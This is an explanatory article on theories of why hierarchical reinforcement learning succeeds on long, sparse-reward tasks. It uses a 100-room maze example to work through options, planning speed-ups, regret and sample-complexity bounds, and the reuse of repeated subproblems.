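# Theories of why hierarchical reinforcement learning succeeds on long tasks with sparse rewards

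## The problem, the vocabulary and the puzzle

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, contrasts this with learning from labelled examples. After each choice, the learner finds out what reward it got and where it ended up, but not which choice would have been best in the long run.

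Hierarchical reinforcement learning methods split a long task into subtasks. One policy picks the subtask and another carries it out. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed an early version in 1993, with "managers" that set goals and "workers" that earn reward for reaching them. Much of the interest since then comes from long tasks with late and rare rewards, where hierarchical programs have often succeeded while non-hierarchical ones made no progress. But Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023) wrote in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the field still lacked a complete understanding of where the efficiency gains come from. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that it is still unclear what makes a good division into subtasks and on which problems it is worth looking for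 one.

### Decision problems and the room maze

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there.

The running example is a maze of 100 rooms in a 10 × 10 square. Each room has 5 × 5 cells, which makes 2,500 cells in all. The learner starts in one corner of the maze and the goal is in the opposite one. It has four actions (up, down, left, right), and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Every wall between two neighbouring rooms has one door. Reaching the goal ends the attempt and earns a reward of 1, which is the only reward in the maze.

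A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. If there is a deadline, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total reward that the policy will collect from there on average. In the maze the total is either 1 or 0, so the value of a cell is simply the probability of reaching the goal from it in time. Writing r(s, a) for the reward and p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in state s′, the best achievable value at step h satisfies

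V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) ]

Under this equation, known as the Bellman equation, the best action has the largest sum of immediate reward and average value of what follows. Most learning algorithms in this literature are ways of solving the equation when the probabilities are unknown.

An episode is one attempt at the task, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. The maze has H = 200. The goal is at least 98 moves from the start, and awkwardly placed doors force detours. Some papers use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. A discount factor of 0.995 roughly corresponds to a 200-step horizon, since 1/(1 − γ) = 200.

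Reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a sparse-reward problem as one where the total reward in any possible episode is at most 1. The maze fits that definition.

### A lock with twenty presses

Suppose a combination lock has four buttons and a code of 20 presses. Any wrong press sends the lock back to the beginning, and the only reward comes when it opens. Only one of the 4^20 possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion, is right. Until the learner finds it, every attempt earns zero reward, so an algorithm that learns from reward alone has nothing to learn from. More generally, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) shows that for any learning algorithm there is a problem with A actions and H steps on which the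 experience it needs grows in proportion to A^H.

The problems in that proof are harder than the lock because each sequence of actions leads to its own states, so seeing the state gives no hint of progress. On the lock, a learner can see which press caused a reset. If it never repeats that press at that position, it makes at most three mistakes per position and opens the lock after at most 60 resets, without any hierarchy. The trillion figure applies to blind search. A hierarchical method that beats blind search may therefore still not beat a careful flat method, meaning a learner with one policy that chooses a primitive action at every step.

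If the blind searcher has four skills, each five presses long, that happen to be the four quarters of the code, it makes four decisions with four options each. There are 4^4 = 256 possible sequences of skills, so the search is smaller by a factor of 4^16, or about 4.3 billion.

All of that saving depends on the learner already having the right four skills. There are 4^5 = 1,024 possible sequences of five presses. If the learner had to treat all of them as skills, it would face four decisions with 1,024 choices each, which gives 1,024^4 = 4^20 combinations, as many as there are without skills. If it had to guess which four sequences to adopt, it would have about 45 billion sets to try, with 256 combinations in each. That is about ten times as many combinations as it would face by choosing each press separately. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches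 a similar conclusion about learning from recorded data. If the skills have to cover every sequence of n actions, the hierarchy needs more data than a flat policy.

### Options, subgoals and the two levels

The lock's skills are macroactions, which are fixed sequences of primitive actions that run the same way whatever the state. They work for the lock because its actions always have their intended effect. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) used a small grid of four rooms, on which the maze here is based. Each move on that grid goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in some other direction otherwise. Five moves in a row all go as intended only 13% of the time, and a fixed sequence cannot correct for a wrong move.

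Their remedy was the option, which has three parts. A start set lists the states in which the option is available. A policy chooses the actions while the option runs. A stopping rule gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. In the maze, "leave by the east door" could be an option. It is available anywhere in a room that has an east door, its policy leads the learner to the door from anywhere in the room, and it stops once the learner is through. An option may also time out after a set number of steps. A single primitive action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a learner can mix the two. Researchers use "skill" more loosely, for macroactions, options and much else.

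With options the decision problem changes its shape. Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process, together with a fixed set of options, forms a semi-Markov decision process, which is a decision problem whose actions may last several steps. The proof is short. Where an option will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect on the way all depend only on the state in which it starts. So at the moment of choosing, the learner needs to know nothing but the current state, just as before. The Bellman equation carries over with options in place of actions:

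V(s) = max over options o of E[ r + γ^k V(s′) ]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, r is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, k is the number of steps it lasts, and s′ is the state in which it stops. Ordinary learning algorithms then work on the new problem, as long as the options stay fixed.

In the maze, the new problem is much shorter. Any two cells of a 5 × 5 room are at most 8 moves apart, and going through the door takes one more move, so a low-level horizon of H_l = 10 steps is enough for any subtask. The shortest route goes through 18 doors and ends with a walk to the goal cell, which makes 19 subtasks, so a high-level horizon of H_h = 20 decisions is enough. The full horizon is H = H_h × H_l = 200.

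The state often splits the same way. The high-level state (S_h) is the room, which has 100 possible values, and the low-level state (S_l) is the cell within the room, which has 25. If the rooms are alike, a policy for leaving a room by its east door can depend on S_l alone.

Many recent systems use a goal-conditioned hierarchy. Drappo, Robert and colleagues, in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a high-level agent giving subgoals to a low-level agent. It has a single low-level policy that takes the subgoal as an extra input, whereas an options method may keep a separate policy for every subtask. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studies a typical design. The high-level policy sets a target position every few steps and learns from the real reward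 summed over those steps. The low-level policy earns an artificial reward that rises as it gets closer to the target, so it can learn from every step even if the real reward stays at zero for the whole episode. It might learn to cross rooms well long before the agent first finds the goal. It might also learn to reach targets that have nothing to do with the goal, since the artificial reward only measures progress toward the targets.

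### Counting episodes

Sample complexity and regret both measure how fast a learner learns. Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. In the maze, ε = 0.1 allows a policy whose chance of reaching the goal is up to ten percentage points below the best. Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with acting optimally from the first step. If the best policy always reaches the goal, a learner that fails the maze a thousand times before its first success has a regret of about a thousand by then.

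Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound that later comparisons lean on. For any algorithm there is a problem with |S| states and |A| actions on which it needs on the order of

|S||A|H²/ε²

episodes, times a factor that grows slowly as δ shrinks. Their hard problem is easy to picture. Chance sends the learner to one of many states, where it takes one action. The action leads either to a good state, which pays 1 on every remaining step, or to a bad state, which pays nothing, and the learner stays there until the end. Each action is in effect a coin toss, and a few of the coins are slightly better than the others. The good state pays almost H in total, so a coin whose odds are better by only ε/H is already worth ε. Telling two such coins apart takes on the order of H²/ε² tosses, and there is a coin for every pair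 of state and action.

The bound also holds for hierarchical algorithms that are given only the size of the problem. A hierarchical algorithm can get below it only by using further structure in the problem, such as repeated rooms.

The H² in Dann and Brunskill's lower bound arises because the good state gives reward on every step. If reward is sparse and the whole episode can give at most 1, the good state is worth 1, the coins have to differ by ε rather than ε/H, and the same construction requires only about |S||A|/ε² episodes. Their theorem therefore does not show that the number of episodes flat learning needs must grow with H² when reward is sparse. Jonsson and colleagues showed that a simple flat algorithm called BPI-UCRL, which plans as though every uncertain move were as good as its data allow, needs at most on the order of |S||A|H²/ε² episodes in the sparse case when δ is small. This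 is the same expression as in the lower bound, but here it only guarantees that one algorithm needs no more episodes than that.

Better flat algorithms exist. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) presented one whose sample complexity grows only with the logarithm of H, apart from an extra term in |S|²|A|. Dann and Brunskill's bound rules out logarithmic growth for problems that can give a reward of 1 on every step, so the number of extra samples a long horizon requires depends heavily on the total reward possible in an episode. The expression |S||A|H²/ε² is still useful for comparison because so many results come in that form. A hierarchical method that needs fewer samples than this on a sparse problem has beaten the guarantee of a simple flat algorithm, but perhaps not that of the best one.

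For the maze, the yardstick gives 2,500 × 4 × 200², or 400 million, and dividing by ε² = 0.01 gives 40 billion episodes. That is a worst-case figure for problems of this size, and the maze is much easier than the worst case. If every move goes where the learner aims it, there are only 10,000 pairs of cell and action to try, and a flat learner that heads for an untried pair in each episode has the full map after at most 10,000 episodes. Real learners do worse when moves are unreliable, or when the states are camera images that a program can't keep track of in a table.

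### Why hierarchy should not help

In a Markov decision process whose state the learner can see in full, some flat policy is always optimal. In a given cell of the maze, a hierarchical policy may go up when its current subtask is to reach the upper door and right when its subtask is to reach the right-hand door. But the best chance of reaching the goal from that cell depends only on the cell and the number of steps left, so one of the two moves is at least as good as the other, and a flat policy can always make that move. Choosing moves this way for every cell and number of steps left gives a flat policy at least as good as the hierarchical one. Nachum and colleagues concluded that hierarchy brings "no theoretical representational benefit" in such systems. Sutton and colleagues had already acknowledged in 1999 that primitive actions can ultimately do just as well as options.

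The condition about seeing the state matters. A learner that saw only its position within the room, and not which room it was in, could gain from a higher level that kept track of the rooms. The hierarchy would then supply memory, which adds power when the state is partly hidden.

When the agent observes the full state, hierarchy can even lower the best performance it can achieve. Jonsson and colleagues note that the best policy within a given hierarchy usually differs from the best policy overall, and that researchers commonly accept this in exchange for faster learning. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from learning the motor control, but it doesn't include the unusual push and jiggle that a sticking door needs. They also warn that finding a good set of subtasks can take more experience than a flat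 learner would need to solve the task.

In a fully observed problem, a flat learner could in principle find a policy as good as a hierarchical learner's, so if hierarchy helps, it does so by making a good policy easier to find. The literature offers several explanations. The first is exploration. A learner that commits to a subtask for ten steps tends to get further from the start than one that makes a new choice at every step, so it is more likely to come across the first reward. Nachum and colleagues attributed most of the benefit to exploration after experiments with simulated four-legged robots. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. This should be faster when the reward has to be traced back through some 20 subtasks instead of 100 or more single moves. The third is reuse, since a learner that has solved one room can apply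 what it learned to the other 99 if they are alike. The fourth concerns function approximators, such as neural networks, which replace a table when there are too many states to list. A network too limited to represent or learn one good policy for the whole task may still learn a good policy for each part.

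## Options supplied in advance: faster planning and lower regret

The easiest case to analyse is a learner that starts with good options. In the maze, it would have one option for each door of each room and one for walking to the goal cell, each following the shortest path. The learner then only has to choose among them. This can reduce the computation needed to plan a route if the learner has a map of the maze, and may reduce the experience it needs if it doesn't.

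### Planning with a map

A program with a map of the maze can solve the Bellman equation by value iteration. It starts with a guess, such as 1 for the goal and 0 for every other cell, then repeatedly sweeps through the maze, recomputing each cell's value from the current values of the cells around it. With a discount factor of 0.995, the correct value of a cell k moves from the goal is 0.995^k. The first sweep gives the correct value to cells next to the goal, the second to cells two moves away, and so on. The start is at least 98 moves from the goal, so its value stays at zero until sweep 98 or later.

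With options, the program recomputes each cell's value from the values of the cells where the options end. The first sweep gives every cell in the goal's room its value, the second reaches the neighbouring rooms, and the start has a value after 19 sweeps.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated faster planning with options on a grid of four rooms. They gave the program eight "hallway options", two per room, each of which leads from anywhere in the room to one of its two exits. When the goal was a hallway cell, the program had accurate values for the adjacent rooms after one sweep and a complete optimal policy after two. With primitive actions, two sweeps reached only the cells within two steps of the goal. The researchers then moved the goal to the middle of a room, where no hallway option ends. Hallway options alone could not solve that task, so they gave the program primitive actions as well.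 Values spread outwards one cell at a time until they reached a hallway, then jumped from room to room, and were close to correct everywhere by the fourth sweep. Planning in the maze would slow down in the same way without an option for the goal cell. The goal is four to eight moves from the last door, so planning would take 22 to 26 sweeps instead of 19.

Fewer sweeps do not always mean less computation. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that adding options to the primitive actions gives the program more choices to evaluate in each state. In the maze, flat value iteration evaluates 2,500 cells × 4 actions × 98 sweeps, or 980,000 choices. The maze's 180 doors give 360 door options, one for each side of a door, and each option is available in 25 cells. That makes 9,000 evaluations per sweep and 171,000 over 19 sweeps.

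But someone also has to work out the options, including where each one ends and how long it takes. Value iteration inside one room needs at most nine sweeps of 25 cells and four actions, which is 900 evaluations per option and 324,000 for all of them. This brings the total to about 495,000, roughly half the number for flat planning.

The program can save more by skipping cells where it makes no decisions. A learner that always runs its options to the end chooses only at the start and just inside a door, about 360 cells in all. Planning over those cells takes some 25,000 evaluations, and nearly all the remaining computation goes into building the options. *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* (2015) reports a similar result from experiments in which the program treated groups of states as one. Options and grouping were worthwhile only when the program used both.

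Sutton and colleagues gave their program the options and an exact model of each, so their sweep counts leave out the computation needed to build them. Choosing the options can be harder still. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) poses the problem of finding the options that let value iteration finish in the fewest sweeps. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best, even when actions always have their intended effect. This is a worst-case result, and a person looking at the maze would immediately pick the doors. But in general, a program can't count on finding ideal options with little computation and so saving time overall.

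### Planning when there are too many states to sweep

Mann and Mannor (2014), in *Scaling Up Approximate Value Iteration with Options*, proved a matching theorem for problems with too many states to list. Approximate value iteration picks a sample of states, simulates every option from each of them, fits a function to the results and repeats. Mann, Mannor and Precup (2015), in *Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions*, gave a fuller version of the theorem. If every option lasts at least d steps on average, the part of the error that comes from stopping after K sweeps is at most proportional to

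γ^(d(K+1))

With primitive actions, d is 1. An option's value is the reward collected along the way plus the old estimate for the state where it ends, discounted by γ^d because that state lies d steps ahead. Any error in the estimate shrinks by the same factor. For γ = 0.995, reducing the initial error to 1% takes about 920 sweeps with primitive actions and about 92 with ten-step options. These numbers are much larger than the maze's 98 and 19 because the theorem covers problems where rewards may continue forever, while the maze has a single goal.

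If the best policy that the options allow is worse than the best policy overall, more sweeps cannot remove the difference. Keeping the primitive actions alongside the options would remove it, but d would then be 1 again and the guaranteed speed-up would disappear.

Mann and Mannor showed that options still speed up planning if the initial value estimates are too low, even if the options are imperfect and only a few states have them. Suppose every cell in the maze starts with a value of 1, which is too high. A single move leads to a neighbour also valued at 1, so the program rates the move at 0.995, while a ten-step option gets only 0.995^10, or 0.95. The program takes the higher number, so the overestimate falls by only half a percent per sweep and takes 98 or more sweeps to reach the true value. The options add computation to each sweep without reducing the number of sweeps. If every cell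 starts at zero instead, the option that first reaches the goal has the higher value, and that value passes straight back to the cell where the option started. Sutton and colleagues had already cited work by Hauskrecht and colleagues in which extra options slowed value iteration after an optimistic start.

The theorem covers only the number of sweeps. Mann and colleagues explain that they left out total computation because it depends so much on the problem. An ordinary simulator runs a ten-step option by running ten steps, so for each sampled state and option, 92 sweeps of ten steps take as much simulation as 920 sweeps of one step. The program still avoids 828 rounds of fitting the value function, which matters more the slower fitting is relative to simulation.

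### Learning without a map

Sutton and colleagues also tested a learner that had no map and had to learn from experience. It used Q-learning, which keeps a value estimate for every pair of state and option. Each time an option ends, the learner moves its estimate towards the reward collected plus the discounted value of the best option in the new state. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate and picks at random 10% of the time. With hallway options it reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. When the goal was in a hallway, it stayed ahead for the whole experiment. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the learner with only hallway options ended up worse than the others, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between hallways.

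Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, gave the first analysis of regret for a learner with options. Their learner lives through one endless run without resets, so regret is the reward it misses compared with the best average reward per step. The difficulty of such a problem depends on its diameter D, the time a good traveller needs on average between the two states that are hardest to connect. A well-known flat algorithm, UCRL, is optimistic about uncertain moves in the same way as BPI-UCRL. Its regret after T steps is at most on the order of D S √(AT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Fruit and Lazaric adapted it to options. If the learner makes n decisions in those T steps, its regret is at most on the order of

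(D_O √S_O + T_max) √(S_O O n) + T (ρ* − ρ*_O)

Here S_O is the number of states in which an option can start or end, O is the number of options, and T_max is the longest time an option can take. D_O is the diameter for a learner that moves only by using options. The last term compares ρ*, the best possible average reward per step, with ρ*_O, the best achievable using only the options.

The options reduce n, the number of decisions, and often S_O as well. The proof sums the learner's uncertainty about the next state over all decisions, then multiplies the sum by the diameter, because a wrong guess about the next state can delay the learner by about one trip across the state space. A learner that makes fewer decisions has fewer terms in this sum.

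Options can also increase regret in two ways. First, D_O can be larger than D because a learner that must finish every option may overshoot and have to come back. Fruit and Lazaric calculated that if options double the diameter, each should last more than nine steps on average to make up for it, as long as none lasts extremely long. Second, the last term is zero only if the options allow an optimal policy. Otherwise it grows in proportion to T, while the regret from learning grows only with the square root of T. Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 1 every 50 steps and the best option policy earns one every 60 steps. After a million steps, the restriction to options alone has lost the learner about 3,300 rewards, and the loss continues at the same rate however well it has learned.

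Their example is an empty square grid, d cells on a side, where the learner returns to a random cell each time it collects the reward. Four options move it left, right, up or down by one to m cells, with every length equally likely. The number of states and choices is the same as with primitive actions, so any gain has to come from the longer moves. On a 50 × 50 grid, which is the maze without its walls, their formula for large grids puts the regret bound with m = 5 at about three quarters of the bound without options. At m = 12 the advantage is gone, and at m = 20 the bound is about 60% higher than without options. In their simulations, regret also fell at first as the options got longer, then rose until it was higher than without options.

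The first set of options was useful because they could stop early. If every option instead moves exactly m cells, the learner can still earn the best average reward, but it may be able to reach the cell next to it only by collecting the reward and landing there at random. The diameter grows by a factor of 1 + m², which is 26 for m = 5, and no choice of m improves the bound.

Another difficulty is that some options have no upper limit on how long they take. In the rooms of Sutton and colleagues, for example, a third of all moves go in the wrong direction, so the learner can revisit a cell before its option ends. For options like these, the regret bound has an extra factor that grows slowly with time, and in a long enough run it is worse than the bound for learning without options. Fruit and Lazaric could not tell whether such options are worse or whether a better proof would remove the factor.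 Their algorithm also needs to know in advance how widely the durations and rewards of the options vary. According to Hu and Leung's *Provably (More) Sample-Efficient Offline RL with Options* (2023), Fruit, Pirotta, Lazaric and Brunskill dropped that requirement in a second 2017 paper and still got a near-optimal regret bound.

### Episodes of fixed length

The maze restarts after 200 steps, and Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023) analysed this kind of fixed-length episode in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms*. If the learner makes d decisions in an average episode, the main part of its regret over K episodes is at most on the order of d H S √(OK), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and O the number of options. The comparable bound for a flat learner with A actions is H² S √(AK). If there are as many options as actions, the bound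 with options is lower by a factor of H/d. In the maze, H is 200 and d is 20, so the bound is ten times lower.

Some of that factor of ten comes from an assumption that does not fit the maze. Their analysis allows the effects of an action to change from one step to the next, so the learner has to learn a separate map for every step. If the map never changes, as in the maze, bounds of this kind improve only by the square root of the ratio, or about a factor of three. Fruit and Lazaric's bound also improves with the square root.

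The comparison also favors options because Drappo and colleagues chose a flat bound from a version of UCRL. They mention that a 2017 flat algorithm by Azar and colleagues has a bound lower by a factor of √(HS). In the maze this factor is √(200 × 2,500), or about 700, so a better flat algorithm improves the guarantee far more than options do. Drappo and colleagues think the same techniques would tighten their own bound, which might preserve the advantage of options, but they left that for later work.

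A more general problem is that these comparisons all divide one upper bound by another, and an upper bound can be much larger than the regret a learner actually incurs. Fruit and Lazaric argue that they derived both bounds with similar techniques, so both should be about equally loose. Their simulations support this for the empty grid, but there is no such check for the bounds with fixed-length episodes.

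### Learning from recorded data

Offline learning, in which a program gets a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't collect more, matters in fields such as healthcare, where trying things out is dangerous. Hu and Leung proved that with options the shortfall in value after K recorded episodes is at most on the order of

√(C H³ Z Z̄ / K)

C measures how well the recordings cover the choices of the best policy. Z is the number of times the best policy picks a new option in an average episode, and Z̄ is the number of different combinations of time step, state and option in which it might do so. With primitive actions, Z is H and Z̄ can be as large as HS, which gives the H⁵S of the flat algorithm used for comparison.

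Suppose the moves in the maze are slippery, so that the learner may end up almost anywhere. The best flat policy has to choose an action in all 2,500 cells, while the best option policy has to choose an option in about 360, which makes Z̄ about seven times smaller. Options also reduce the decisions per episode from 200 to 20, which makes Z ten times smaller. If the recordings cover both policies equally well, learning with options takes about 70 times fewer episodes for the same guarantee.

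This result holds when the recordings were collected with the same options and list which option was running. If they list only states and primitive actions, the program has to infer what each option would have done, and the bound on the shortfall rises by a factor of √S, or 50 in the maze. Hu and Leung acknowledge that the bound is then generally no better than the flat one, though it can be better when the horizon is much longer than the number of states. With such recordings, however, the program can evaluate options that nobody had thought of when the data was collected.

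Hu and Leung also found that options can help even when they exclude the best policy. With few recorded episodes, a flat learner makes large errors because it has to estimate so much. An option learner may then find a better policy, since its errors are smaller and the loss from excluding the best policy is modest. As the number of episodes grows, the flat learner's errors shrink, but the option learner's loss from the restriction remains.

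### Does hierarchy cut the horizon from T to T/K?

Drappo and colleagues attribute the gain from options to a shorter planning horizon. Many people who build hierarchical systems give the same explanation without proving a theorem. In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated search drone whose high-level policy sets a new subgoal every K = 30 steps. They write that this "intuitively reduces the effective horizon from T to T/K" and should make learning more efficient and make it easier to trace rewards back to earlier decisions.

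The argument is that a learner needs more episodes when the horizon is longer, and that the high-level policy has a shorter horizon, which is true if the low-level skills already exist. One basis for the first claim is bounds such as |S||A|H²/ε², which came to 40 billion episodes in the maze. Replacing H = 200 with 20 decisions divides that by 100, to 400 million.

In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the horizon H even when reward is sparse and an episode can give at most 1 in total. All the algorithms known at the time were consistent with this conjecture. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the limit on total reward also makes the comparison between long and short tasks fair.

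Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, refuted the conjecture. They first showed that one finite list of policies contains a nearly optimal policy for every problem with S states and A actions. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed to test all its policies grows only with the logarithm of its length, and that logarithm grows with log H.

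The learner can test so many policies because they share data. Whenever it tries an action in a state, it stores the outcome. To evaluate a new policy, it starts at the first state, finds the action the policy would take there, uses the next stored outcome of that action that it has not yet used for this policy, and continues from the resulting state. This produces an episode with the same probabilities as a real one. The learner collects new episodes only if it is likely to run out of stored outcomes. A policy that often exhausts them must visit some state and action more than any earlier policy did, so running it adds data where data was lacking.

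Their algorithm was a proof of principle. It takes exponential time, and its episode count grows very fast with the number of states. The flat algorithm that Zhang, Ji and Du presented in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* runs in polynomial time and needs on the order of

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, times logarithmic factors. It learns a map and plans on it with a bonus for choices it has rarely tried. The horizon drops out because the total reward is at most 1. The outcome of an episode can then vary only so much, and the uncertainty from all its steps together has to fit within that limit however many steps there are. The first term matches the lower bound for problems that last a single step.

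In the maze with ε = 0.1, the two terms add up to about 250 million episodes, fewer than the 400 million from the T/K argument. The flat algorithm reaches this total with the full 200-step horizon, so a shorter horizon does not by itself mean that a tabular learner needs fewer episodes.

Options can still lower the number of episodes through S and A. Suppose the learner decides only in the 360 or so cells where options end, has about 1,330 cell-option pairs to learn, and faces a deadline of 20 decisions. The same formula then gives about 5 million episodes, fifty times fewer. All these figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratio means much. The gain comes from having fewer pairs to learn. If options could start and end in every cell and were as numerous as the actions, the formula would give no gain beyond the logarithm.

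The T/K argument still partly applies in other situations. Zhang, Ji and Du point out that if the map changes from step to step, any algorithm's regret must grow by an extra factor of √H, because the learner has more to find out. The theorems also count episodes, not planning sweeps, and a program that plans on its map still needs fewer sweeps with options. In the maze it needed 19 instead of 98.

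The most important exception is that hardly any practical system resembles these algorithms, which count how often they have tried each action in each state and favor those they have tried least. Elashaal and colleagues compared their hierarchy with soft actor-critic, a flat method that uses neural networks and explores by adding randomness to its actions. None of the horizon-free guarantees covers soft actor-critic, and a long horizon may well hurt it badly. The hierarchy beat only this one flat method, which explores poorly. Its low-level policy also earned a reward at every step for getting closer to its subgoal, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the shorter high-level horizon.

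### Who pays for the options

All the theorems about options in this section, online and offline, assume a fixed set of options and leave out the work of creating them. In the maze, building the options took more computation than using them. Mann and colleagues note that options designed by experts require no extra computation, but if a program generates the options, that computation should be included in the total. They suggest that methods that need a lot of computation to find options could still be worthwhile if the program reuses the options on many tasks.

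Suppose the goal moves to a different cell every day. Building the 360 door options takes 324,000 evaluations once. Each new goal needs one more option, for the last stretch, and about 25,000 evaluations of planning, compared with up to 980,000 for flat value iteration. After ten goals, the approach with options has used about 0.6 million evaluations, including those for building the options, and flat value iteration has used up to 9.8 million.

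It is harder for options to save experience in the same way. A learner that has explored the maze well enough to build good door options also has a map, and a flat learner with that map can plan a route to any new goal without any more experience. The fair comparison is therefore between a learner that keeps its options and a flat learner that keeps its map. Options save experience when the learner can't store a usable map, or when what it learns in one place also applies in places it hasn't visited.

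Some theorists have tried to account for the effort of finding the options. In 2014, Brunskill and Li studied option discovery in lifelong learning, where a learner faces a series of tasks. Hu and Leung credit them with a bound on the sample complexity of learning in semi-Markov decision processes. Fruit and Lazaric object that the bound does not carry over directly to options in an ordinary Markov decision process, because it treats each option as indivisible.

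In *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Chua, Lei and Lee (2021) studied a learner that trains on a set of tasks before facing a new one. All the tasks share a hierarchical structure in how actions move the learner between states, but this structure is hidden from the learner. Their algorithm finds it efficiently if the training tasks are diverse enough, and they then bound the algorithm's regret on the new task. Diversity matters because if every training goal lay due east of the start, the learner would practise using the east doors but might never find out that the north doors are useful.

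The learner still has to do the work of building the hierarchy, but it does this during training. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many later tasks share the same structure. A learner with only one task cannot spread the work over other tasks, and has to find its options while it is still looking for the reward.

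## Repeated subproblems: learning one room and reusing it

A learner with only one task can still reuse what it learns if parts of the task repeat, as the rooms do in the maze. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) calculated how much experience and computation this repetition can save.

### Which rooms count as the same

Wen and colleagues split a problem's states into groups, such as the rooms of the maze. Each group becomes a subproblem made up of the group's states and its exit states, which are the states outside the group that the learner can reach from inside with one action. The subproblem ends when the learner reaches an exit state. A room's exit states are the cells just beyond its doors.

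Two subproblems are equivalent if there is a one-to-one match between their states, exits with exits, under which every action has the same effects and earns the same reward. Three numbers then describe the division:

- M is the number of states in the largest subproblem, including its exits.
- K is the number of different kinds of subproblem.
- |E| is the number of exit states in the whole problem.

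An interior room of the maze has 25 cells and four exits, so M is 29. Suppose that doors between side-by-side rooms are always in the same row of the room, and doors between stacked rooms in the same column. Rooms then differ only in which walls have doors. The 64 interior rooms are one kind, the 32 edge rooms that aren't corners form four kinds, and each of the four corner rooms is its own kind, so K = 9. Rotating one corner room to look like another doesn't make them the same kind, because "up" must do the same thing in both. The maze has about 360 exit states.

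The goal doesn't create another kind of room because it lies in a corner room, which was already unique. If it were in an interior room, it would create a tenth kind. Irregular doors would reduce reuse much more. If each door could be anywhere along its wall, an interior room would have 5^4 = 625 possible layouts, and hardly any two rooms would match.

### Learning by sampling mazes

The learner in the theorem uses posterior sampling, a method Malcolm Strens introduced in 2000. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every maze the learner considers possible. At the start of each episode, it draws one complete maze at random according to the current probabilities. It works out the best policy for that maze, follows it for the whole episode and records what happens. Then it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so mazes that fit the record become more likely.

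The random draw makes the learner explore. Its draws differ most in the places it knows least about, and occasionally one includes a shortcut through one of those places. The learner goes there to use the shortcut and finds out whether it exists. Once it has enough data about a place, all its draws agree there and it stops exploring that place.

Wen and colleagues exploit repetition by using a prior that contains only mazes with the nine kinds of room. When the learner bumps into a wall in one interior room, it can rule out a door at that spot in all 64 interior rooms. It has to learn about 9 × 25 × 4 = 900 cell-action pairs instead of 10,000.

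If the learner always finds the best policy for the maze it drew, its Bayesian regret over T episodes is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) M √K √(|A| T)

times a logarithmic factor. "Bayesian" means that the regret is an average over all the mazes in the prior, weighted by their probabilities. Osband, Russo and Van Roy had proved the same bound in 2013 for posterior sampling in general, but with |S| where this one has M√K. In the maze, 29 × √9 = 87 replaces 2,500, so the bound is 29 times lower. Since the average loss per episode shrinks with √T, the new bound guarantees any given average loss after about 800 times fewer episodes.

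### Where the factor of 29 comes from

Wen and colleagues attribute the improvement to two sources. First, the learner has fewer distinct states to learn about, which replaces one factor of √|S| with √(MK). In the maze, this reduces the factor from 50 to 16, a threefold gain. Second, each action has fewer possible outcomes, because a move can end only in the same room or just outside it rather than anywhere in the maze. This replaces another factor of √|S| with √M, reducing it from 50 to 5.4, a ninefold gain.

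Most of the improvement therefore does not come from repetition. If no two rooms were alike, K would be 100 and M√K would be 290, still almost nine times lower than 2,500.

The ninefold gain also depends on comparison with a weak flat bound. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026) reports that the 2017 flat algorithm by Azar and colleagues has regret that grows with √|S| rather than |S|, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm doesn't require advance knowledge of which states are close together. In the units used above, its bound has a factor of √2,500 = 50, compared with 87 in the bound for repeated rooms. The flat bound also holds for every maze, not just on average over a prior.

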